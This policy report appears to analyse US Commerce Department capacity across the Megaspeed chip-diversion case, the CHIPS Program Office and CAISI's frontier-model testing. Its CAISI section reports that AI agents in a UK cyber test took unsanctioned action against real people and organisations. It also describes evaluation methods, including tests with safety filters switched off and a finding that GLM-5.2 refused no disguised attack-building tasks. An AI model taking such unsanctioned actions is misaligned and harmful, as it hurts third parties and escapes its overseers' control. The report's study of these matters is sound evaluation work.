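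The reported sequence of events does not establish that the emails caused the pause, though some coverage linked the two, as in the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. Prosecutors often ask another agency to stand back from a criminal case to avoid disturbing witnesses or evidence, and the staff reportedly refused the meeting. If Kessler did invite Nvidia to approach the investigators, that was poor judgment regardless of the outcome, because they were relying on Nvidia's sales records as evidence. Commerce's spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and, like Kessler in the reported exchange, used the phrase "strictly by the book".

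Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025, three months after the joint visit. On 12 November 2026, its Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US had provided little. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that officials from both countries discussed the case in Washington that week and agreed to keep talking.

Singapore's police had found no offence at that point, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). This is weak evidence in Megaspeed's favour if the police did not have the American files. Singapore is still investigating possible breaches of its own law and checking end users and documents (Wong, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

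Criticism also came from within the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that Treasury, State and Defense had for months favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). "Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in Lotz's *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (2026). Three days later President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate about his department's handling of export controls, according to Digital Journal's *Political fallout widens in Nvidia spy scandal* (2026).

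On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything the export regulations cover, and BIS will presume that licence applications should be denied. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

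Two weeks later, prosecutors alleged that diversion had taken place. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen accused of using his companies as a front to order servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. The indictment added him to a case brought in March against a co-founder of Super Micro and one of its sales managers. Prosecutors say that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies makes components for Chinese missiles and radar. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) values the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion.

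The indictment does not charge Megaspeed itself. The co-founder is awaiting trial, and the other two defendants are fugitives. No court has yet tested the allegations. But the Attorney General said the Justice Department had been investigating for over a year with Commerce and the FBI, and the new charges are the best evidence so far that moving the case did not lead officials to drop it.

### What staff could and could not have fixed

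Commerce had the legal authority it needed. It could demand records, arrange a visit and restrict sales to the company, and it eventually did all three.

Shortages of staff and information probably explain some of the slow start. At least four months passed between the opening of the inquiry in 2024 and the request for Nvidia's records in May 2025. Neither department has explained the delay, but Kessler testified that agents had more leads than they could handle, which makes understaffing plausible. Investigators also had to ask for sales figures that an analyst could have started with if BIS routinely received data on who buys AI servers.

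Staffing is a much weaker explanation for the delay in listing Megaspeed. BIS filed the rule 17 months after its agents visited the company. Officials need some time to research and draft an Entity List entry, but they had interviewed the chief executive by June 2025. They also did not need to prove a crime, since the rule relies on a risk of diversion.

The rules for listing companies make the delay odder. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury decides whom to list, and it can add a company by majority vote. If Bessent's account is right, three of the five departments were in favour, a majority if Treasury was taking part. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, which is presumably what Bessent meant by the "pen". It looks as if the experts' findings had reached senior officials, who did not agree to act on them.

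There is a reasonable argument for waiting to list a company publicly, because a listing can show suspects how much the government knows while prosecutors are still collecting evidence. Megaspeed already knew it was under investigation, but its alleged associates may not have. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which reduced the risk of delay. Some risk remained, because a company cut off by one seller can still buy through intermediaries, as the indictment alleges Megaspeed did.

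Trade policy also influenced the list. BIS had paused additions in October 2025, around the time the United States and China agreed to a trade truce. It had added hundreds of parties in fiscal 2023, so it was capable of making additions. The Megaspeed listing interrupted the pause, but none of the seven companies is in China, so listing them tested the truce less than listing a large Chinese manufacturer would have. The truce also put the affiliates rule on hold, so BIS had to find and name each of the seven companies itself.

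Former Commerce officials have made a broader complaint, telling CBS News that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. People who leave an agency on bad terms may exaggerate its faults, but these officials' account fits Bessent's, and he had no obvious reason to help them.

The joint statement instead cited results, including an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. It gave no dollar amounts and did not specify the periods compared. Penalties are also a poor measure of how much smuggling an agency stops, because one settlement can make up most of the total. In 2023, for example, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei.

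### More work and a larger budget request

On 16 November, three days after Bessent's criticism, BIS issued the rule his department had helped to write, which extends chip controls to Malaysia and elsewhere. The rule also targets remote access, which closes part of the gap that renting had left but makes investigators' work harder. Besides locating smuggled servers, they must now establish who is using rented ones. A customer can sign up through one shell company, pay through another and log in from a third country. The evidence is in contracts, payment records and network logs held by the data centre, which an agent trained to inspect cargo may not know how to read.

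BIS will also have more sites to check. If a data centre gets a licence on condition that it keeps out certain customers, BIS needs to check it when the servers arrive and for years afterwards. Without the later checks, compliance depends on the operator's honesty.

In July, before this rule, Kessler asked to expand Export Enforcement to 669 positions and raise its funding from $122 million to $301 million. The cost per position would rise from about $408,000 to $450,000, so most of the increase would pay for more people. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth about eight times the budget Kessler requested.

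That comparison makes the request look cheap, but without a workforce plan it is hard to tell whether 669 is the right number. A unit that more than doubles in a year or two will also struggle to train its recruits, because new agents need experienced colleagues to learn from. Congress could reasonably fund the increase in stages, starting with officers in Southeast Asia and analysts who understand servers, since those shortages are the easiest to connect to the known cases.

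### Better data, located chips and paid informants

Better data would make each agent more useful. BIS could require chipmakers and server manufacturers to report the serial numbers and buyers of their most advanced products, then compare the reports with customs records and the electricity supply at the declared site. Sellers already keep most of this information. They would object to handing over customer lists because a leak would help competitors, and the objection would be fair if BIS could not protect the lists. BIS has difficulty sharing even its own background reports with Defense, so it would probably need new computer systems first.

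Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give Commerce 180 days to require that advanced chips have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or that someone had tampered with the mechanism.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in Malaysia. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least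 26 milliseconds, and the chip's owner could delay the reply but not speed it up.

Location checks would work well against dummy servers, because a replica without the real chip could not sign the reply, as long as nobody had copied the secret key. A chip may stop replying because a smuggler has disconnected it, or because it is broken, in storage or on a network that its owner has sealed off for security. BIS would still have to send someone to find out, and too many false alarms would use up the time the system was supposed to save. Location checks would also not reveal forbidden rentals, since the chips would be where they should be.

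Nvidia has objected strongly to building controls into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that backdoors and "kill switches" would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. The argument is strongest against a switch that could disable a chip remotely, which the Chip Security Act as introduced would not require. Software that only reports a location is a smaller risk, though any mandatory code on millions of chips is a target for attackers. By December 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that could help customers establish where their chips were, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether such software should be mandatory and whether a mandate would damage trust.

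Chipmakers warn that tighter controls will push customers towards Chinese suppliers, and they have reason to worry. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and buyers elsewhere might also prefer a chip that does not send information to an American company or agency. How much business chipmakers would lose depends on how good the alternatives are. Buyers who need the fastest chips have fewer alternatives than those who can use slower ones.

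Another bill from 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. American securities regulators already run a similar scheme. Smuggling on the scale that prosecutors allege needs warehouse workers, accountants, freight agents and people to build the replicas, any of whom could give investigators information that is missing from sales records. A share of a large fine might persuade some of them to take the risk. The rewards would also attract weak tips, and honest companies worry about the cost of answering them. Export Enforcement already has a backlog of leads, so it would need analysts to sort the tips before a reward programme could do much good.

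## The CHIPS Program Office: a specialist staff built quickly and then cut

Commerce recently recruited scarce specialists quickly. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 gave it $39 billion to subsidise semiconductor factories in the United States and $11 billion for research. The American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to an industry estimate in GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). Commerce set up a CHIPS Program Office inside NIST to award the $39 billion. Within two years the office was negotiating with all five companies that make the most advanced chips. In 2025 the office lost a large part of its staff.

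### Recruiting from nothing

Mike Schmidt, the office's first director, was also its first employee, in September 2022. For several months it had five employees of its own and up to 30 people on loan from the rest of Commerce. Schmidt and two other former leaders, Todd Fisher and Sara Myers, described those years in an interview, Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*

Commerce could spend 2% of the programme's money, or $780 million, on running it. Schmidt expected this to last 20 to 30 years, an average of $26 million to $39 million a year, with more spent early on. Unlike BIS, the office did not have to win a new budget every year, because Congress had provided the money in advance.

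The act also let the office hire 25 people at salaries above the normal federal scale. The government's personnel office added direct-hire authority and "excepted service" posts, which gave managers more freedom to choose whom to hire. Myers, who ran operations, said she had never had either in 16 years in government. The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reported in *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024) that NIST assigned four personnel specialists to work only on CHIPS hiring.

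Fisher, the chief investment officer, came from the private-equity firm KKR. He wanted small teams, each with a senior person who could deal with a chief executive and younger people who could build financial models. The office hired from Goldman Sachs and Blackstone, brought chip engineers out of retirement, and took on experienced government lawyers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called candidates herself. Myers put the average time to hire at about 67 days, compared with roughly 100 across the government. The office had about 100 people by June 2023 and 139 by January 2024. By August it had 175, according to Advisor Perspectives' *With US Chips Act Money Mostly Divvied Up, the Real Test Begins* (2024).

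Commerce OIG found that NIST had hired 149 people for the two CHIPS offices, beating its goal of 135, but criticised it for having no comprehensive workforce plan. Officials said they had been too rushed to write one. Myers called the criticism "absolutely absurd". She has a point, since the office had recruited the people it wanted, and it needed a plan less than BIS does because it already had its money. But a plan would have set out which skills the office needed after it signed the awards, and the staff who did that later work were the first to be cut.

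### From application to payment

A company first filed a statement of interest, which helped the office predict its workload. It could then submit a short pre-application for feedback before submitting a full application. In the main competition, the office received 692 statements, 167 pre-applications and 92 full applications, according to Commerce OIG's *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*.

Reviewers judged each application on six criteria. The project's effect on economic and national security counted most. The others were commercial viability, financial strength, technical readiness, workforce plans and wider benefits, such as research spending. Applicants had to reach a minimum on all six, but the office did not add up points. Schmidt worried that a fixed formula might exclude a company as important as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for an unforeseen reason.

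GAO found that staff checked the claims in companies' applications against market data, visited sites, interviewed potential customers and asked the Defense Department what it needed. They hired consultants for some specialist questions, such as construction.

An investment committee then worked out the smallest grant that would make the project worth building. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and its future profits are worth $13 billion today, after allowing for the return the company demands, leaving a $7 billion gap. If a 25% federal tax credit covers $5 billion of that, the grant has to cover the other $2 billion, or 10% of the factory's cost. The office generally aimed for grants of 5% to 15% of a project's cost.

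This method rewards a company for understating its profits, because a lower forecast justifies a larger grant. To discourage low forecasts, the office negotiated agreements for 27 of the first 40 projects, under which the company would share any profits above a set threshold. The thresholds were well above the forecasts, so the office did not expect to collect much.

Successful applicants received nonbinding preliminary terms. The office then rechecked the main facts and risks before negotiating a final contract with milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. Companies paid their own costs first and received grant money after proving they had met a milestone. If they missed a final deadline, Commerce could demand money back.

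Intel, the largest American chip manufacturer on the list, submitted its last application in September 2023. The office sent it draft terms that Thanksgiving and announced a preliminary award in March 2024. In August Intel disclosed serious business problems and plans to cut more than 15,000 jobs. Its final award was $7.865 billion, the largest grant to any company. The grant consisted of $3.94 billion for three factories in Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for Ohio, $500 million for New Mexico and $65 million for training. Intel also won a separate award of up to $3 billion, which the Defense Department manages, to make secure chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

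The milestones were a sensible protection against Intel's troubles, because Intel would receive money for a factory only as it built one. It is still fair to ask whether an office with so many financiers should have foreseen those troubles.

### Why the first award took two years

Commerce signed its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the act passed. By the end of January 2025 it had signed 20, worth up to $33.7 billion in grants. The approaching change of administration presumably helped speed up the signings.

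Other agencies caused some of the early delay. Schmidt said the first call for applications took three months to write and another three to negotiate with the rest of the government. NASA asked the office to make clear that it would fund chip factories in space as well as on Earth. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the office was also expected to publish its reporting requirements before it had negotiated any deals. It resisted, and took two years to settle what companies should report.

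A 1931 law, the Davis-Bacon Act, caused more trouble. It requires builders on federally funded projects to pay local prevailing wages. Companies accepted the wages, but the office had encouraged them to start building before their awards were final, so they then faced having to check past pay for as many as 20,000 workers who had already left a site. Fisher admitted that the office had not foreseen this.

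CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS* explains that federal funding also requires a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which was new to chipmakers. The office hired environmental specialists and began assessments early. Congress then exempted most of the projects, so the review probably delayed them less than many had feared.

According to Fisher, the slowest part of negotiating preliminary terms was ordinary bargaining over how much the government would pay and when. The companies making the most advanced chips had asked for about $75 billion and got about $25 billion. Final contracts then stalled because the government's draft gave it wide discretion to stop payments or reclaim money, and companies asked who would be running the office in ten years. Their concern was justified, since Commerce renegotiated awards with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026.

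The journalist Ezra Klein cited the office as an example of "everything-bagel liberalism", meaning programmes overloaded with secondary aims. Critics particularly disliked a requirement that companies seeking large awards submit childcare plans. Schmidt replied that the critics had missed how flexibly the office weighed applications. He said he had spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies and perhaps 30 minutes on childcare.

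The former leaders are defending their own record, but their explanation is plausible because companies had far more money at stake in the size and timing of payments than in a childcare plan. The extra conditions did cost companies something. Nine companies later renegotiated their workforce terms, and the changes included dropping childcare requirements, though some of that may reflect the new administration's preferences more than the companies' costs.

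### The 2025 cuts and Intel's new terms

In March 2025 the office was about to lose two fifths of its staff, Quartz reported, citing Bloomberg. About 20 people had accepted an offer to resign, and about 40 recent hires, whom agencies can dismiss more easily, expected to be laid off. That implies the staff would fall from around 150 to 90. TweakTown's *US CHIPS Act is in trouble* repeated a Korean press report that more than 120 of 150 had left. The figure of 120 is third-hand, and later departures might explain part of the difference.

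The cuts largely spared the people negotiating with companies and fell on those tracking whether companies kept their promises. The office's leaders reportedly met Lutnick to argue against this. Monitoring is the last stage of a grant programme, so the office had probably hired its monitors most recently, which left them with the least job protection just as their work was starting. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the administration was also reviewing the terms of the awards and reportedly planned to delay some payments.

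On 31 March a presidential order put the office under a new United States Investment Accelerator, which helps companies with investments of more than $1 billion. This placed the office's monitors in an organisation whose main job is to attract and speed up investment.

The CHIPS Program Office, still within NIST, remains responsible for monitoring the awards, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). Its new head is Bill Frauenhofer (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints Bill Frauenhofer as Director*). Under him, the office advertised for a chief portfolio management officer, the senior post that oversaw milestone payments under the previous leadership.

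In August 2025 Commerce rewrote Intel's award. The government received 9.9% of Intel's shares, then worth $8.9 billion, and in return Commerce removed every milestone Intel had not yet met. Under the new terms, the projects counted as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it had already done. Intel has received the full $7.865 billion and no longer has to report progress on the old milestones.

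The government's Intel shares were worth about $44.6 billion in July 2026, five times their value when Commerce acquired them. But the share price can rise even if Intel doesn't finish its Ohio factory, and Commerce can no longer withhold money to make sure that it does. The government also now profits when Intel sells more chips, while BIS, which is part of Commerce, decides whether Intel may export the most sensitive ones.

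Commerce had paid companies $13.1 billion by April 2026. Intel received 60% of that, largely without having to meet milestones. The other companies were still under the original system, and GAO found no sign that it had stopped working. They had completed 24 milestones, all by the contractual deadlines, and 18 of the 24 payments matched the agreed amounts. GAO said payments could differ for valid reasons. These results are reassuring about the remaining monitoring, but another 125 milestones are still to come, some in the 2030s.

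GAO's *Selected Programs Did Not Fully Include Identified Practices to Enhance Oversight* (2025) found that the CHIPS programme followed eight of nine recommended practices against fraud and waste, but lacked a procedure for evaluating audits, including those that look for overpayments. Commerce was the only one of four agencies that did not agree with GAO's recommendations. In August 2026 the inspector general opened an *Audit of NIST's Oversight of Semiconductor Incentives Program Disbursements* (2026), which will examine whether companies spent the money as the rules require.

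The separate research office has changed more drastically. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the office's $11 billion. GAO found that the department had no adequate plan for meeting the law's requirements for a national semiconductor research centre, and Commerce agreed to write one.

### What a regulator could copy

BIS and CAISI could copy much of the CHIPS Program Office's approach to recruitment. They would need faster hiring rules, personnel staff assigned to recruitment, and permission to pay some specialists more. Funding guaranteed for several years would help as much as any of these, because few people leave a good job for one that may disappear in the next budget. None of these measures would stop a later administration from cutting the staff, as happened in 2025.

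Raimondo's personal involvement is harder to copy, since a secretary can be that involved in only one or two offices at a time. Fisher told Schmidt that "nothing about it seems repeatable or sustainable". Most of the private-sector recruits have since returned to industry. Such turnover suits a programme that needs many negotiators for two years, but a regulator would lose its experts just as they learned the job. A regulator would also need strict conflict-of-interest rules for staff who judge companies that might soon employ them.

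The office's flexibility in judging applications would be risky for a regulator. A grant office can treat two companies differently because it thinks one matters more to national security. A regulator that treated companies differently when restricting products would need to explain the difference carefully, and might have to defend it in court.

The biggest difference between the CHIPS office and a regulator is that the office was giving money away. Companies disclosed their profit forecasts, supply-chain maps and security risks because they wanted billions of dollars. An AI developer that refuses to show CAISI an unreleased model loses no grant, and a chip smuggler has a strong incentive to hide its records. A regulator therefore needs legal power to demand information, penalties for withholding it and more staff to check it. Even the CHIPS office, with $39 billion to offer, needed profit-sharing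 agreements to discourage companies from skewing their forecasts.

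## The government's centre for testing frontier AI models

Several leading developers have agreed to show CAISI their unreleased models, although it can neither pay them nor compel them to cooperate, and some have fixed flaws it found. But the centre is small, it has had no permanent director since July 2026, and in June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models.

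### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in Britain. According to a wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, and it received its first $10 million the following month. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

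When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Commerce Department kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also told the centre to track how American AI compares with foreign AI, look for backdoors in rivals' models, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Testing for dangers can conflict with resisting foreign regulation, because if CAISI reported a serious danger in an American model, foreign governments would have a reason to regulate it.

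The centre's daily work seems to have changed little despite its new name. Two people familiar with the centre said it was still testing models and doing research much as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article that argues for a stronger centre.

The centre still called itself CAISI in mid-August 2026. In late September, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. NIST had retitled its AI web page by 30 September, and by 12 October Reuters was calling the centre CAISSI, short for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

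### How the centre tests a model

In 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that give it access to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to follow Lutnick's directions. Microsoft agreed to help design tests for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation*. In May the Commerce Department removed its description of the three agreements from its website without saying why, though the agreements may still be in force.

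The kind of access matters as much as permission to test. Developers add filters to their public models to block dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may measure the filters and miss what the model can do without them. For some tests, CAISI has used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with these filters switched off, which it could get only with the developers' help.

CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download them. It downloads the model and runs it on rented cloud servers, which also keeps its private test questions away from the developer.

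The centre then needs a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Outsiders can check results on a public benchmark, but its answers may have ended up in a model's training data. CAISI therefore writes some tests itself and keeps them secret. For PortBench, it asks the model to rewrite a working program in another programming language. Hidden test cases then measure how much of the new version works. Methods for running and reporting such tests are not settled, and in early 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

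Next, testers try to get the model to show its full ability. They give it tools and let it work in a loop, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. They also set a budget, usually in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A budget that is too small makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

CAISI has set a limit of one million weighted tokens per task on several tests. Tokens the model writes count in full. Each new token it reads counts at 23%, and every token it reads, new or repeated, counts at a further 2%. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads a million new ones, but rereads its notes so often that its total reading comes to 20 million. It has used 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, which is close to the limit.

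Finally, testers have to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. A model may have failed because it lacked the ability, because it refused, or because a tool broke, and it may have succeeded by taking a shortcut. Reading transcripts takes time and expertise, and one attempt at a long task can produce far more text than a person can read closely.

Testing capable agents can itself cause harm. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In October, NIST's CAISI and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for such incidents. It advises developers and testers to monitor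 their agents, keep evidence, be ready to shut agents down, and notify the government. Since notification is voluntary, the government may never hear about an accident inside a company.

### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with leading American models on nine benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks are below, with scores as percentages.

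| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
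| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve school competition maths | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The maths test does little to distinguish the models, because all four get nearly everything right. The programming tests are more informative. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public bug-fixing test and by 36 on PortBench. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench because GLM-5.2 had seen material from the public test in training, or because PortBench is harder and so leaves more room for models to differ. Either way, a government that relied on Z.ai's own figures would have overestimated the model.

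To test the model fairly, CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends and its preferred wording for maths questions. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without that wording. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to make sure its setup worked.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

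p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability (θ) equals the difficulty (δ). CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, gives scores on such a scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the American frontier.

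GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI calculates a separate score for cyber tasks because a single ability score can hide such strengths and weaknesses.

The centre also tested whether GLM-5.2 refuses harmful requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack, without saying the purpose was malicious, it refused none. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its tendency to refuse.

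GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI scored how fully the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon. A better test would measure "uplift", the difference between what people can do with and without a model. In November the centre released a draft guide to such tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and will take comments until 22 February 2027.

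CAISI finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model 22 days after its release and published a summary on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). That was soon enough to help companies decide whether to use the model, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

The centre was faster with the next leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, which it tested with its British counterpart. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the company's planned deadline for making it downloadable. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though no one was defending the network.

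The assessment was quick but narrow, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a few tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber score therefore rests on ExploitBench alone. The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's own report, so differences of two or three points between reports deserve little weight.

### Money, staff and access to secrets

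CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government computer projects. Transformer reports that the loan covers two years, which brings the centre's funding to about $15 million a year. The loan can pay for computing but is poorly suited to hiring permanent staff.

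The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), about $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations. The request would also fund 34 new positions for AI work at NIST. It would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, although about two thirds of that cut comes from the end of one-off projects that Congress added.

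The extra money does not seem to have arrived. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and on 8 November ABC News still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. Support for an increase extends beyond the administration's critics. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and the Republican sponsor of a bill to establish the centre in law thinks it needs close to $100 million.

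Kratsios also said it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more at a private company, and he wanted experts to come for "tours of duty". The centre has attracted some prominent people this way, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But short tours would bring the same turnover as at the CHIPS Program Office, and a testing centre cannot compare new models with old ones unless someone remembers how it ran last year's tests.

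Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. It therefore has nearly twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on computing or higher pay. The eight-to-one funding ratio in other reports leaves out the American loan, and both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute drew interest from other governments in April when it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

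A lack of computing power does not seem to have limited the tests CAISI has published. It ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. But the cost of computing will grow as models take on longer tasks. The institutes allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each of its ten attempts on the simulated network.

The centre is more clearly limited by its access to secrets. Its mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, but some of the most useful knowledge about cyberattacks and weapons is classified. On 2 June 2026 the President ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. This was a reasonable choice because the NSA has expertise that the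 centre lacks, but it left the government's main testing centre without a leading role in testing the abilities that most worried officials. The guidance on incidents that the centre wrote with the NSA in October suggests that the two do work together.

### Changes of director and the order to stop publishing

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Transformer reported. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, took over but resigned three months later, in July.

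According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, and any candidate for the permanent job will know what happened to Burns.

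The order to stop publishing came in June. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote about it to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd said that published results help outside researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the agency and publish "to the extent possible".

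The Wall Street Journal report that Budd cited linked the White House's tighter control to national-security concerns. There is a good case for keeping some results secret, since a description of how a model broke into a particular system could help an attacker do the same. The case for withholding overall scores is much weaker, because they are of little use to an attacker, and companies and other agencies need them to choose between models. The administration had asked Congress for money to publish evaluations two months earlier.

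CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after the reported order, and both include scores for American models as a comparison. But members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and ABC News wrote in November that the centre no longer published its research. NIST's list of AI news, which runs to late November, includes guidance the centre has issued since the summer but no further tests of models. These accounts would be consistent if the order was mainly about American models, or if officials made exceptions for Chinese ones. The public would then get the centre's findings on foreign models but no reports devoted to the models that most Americans use.

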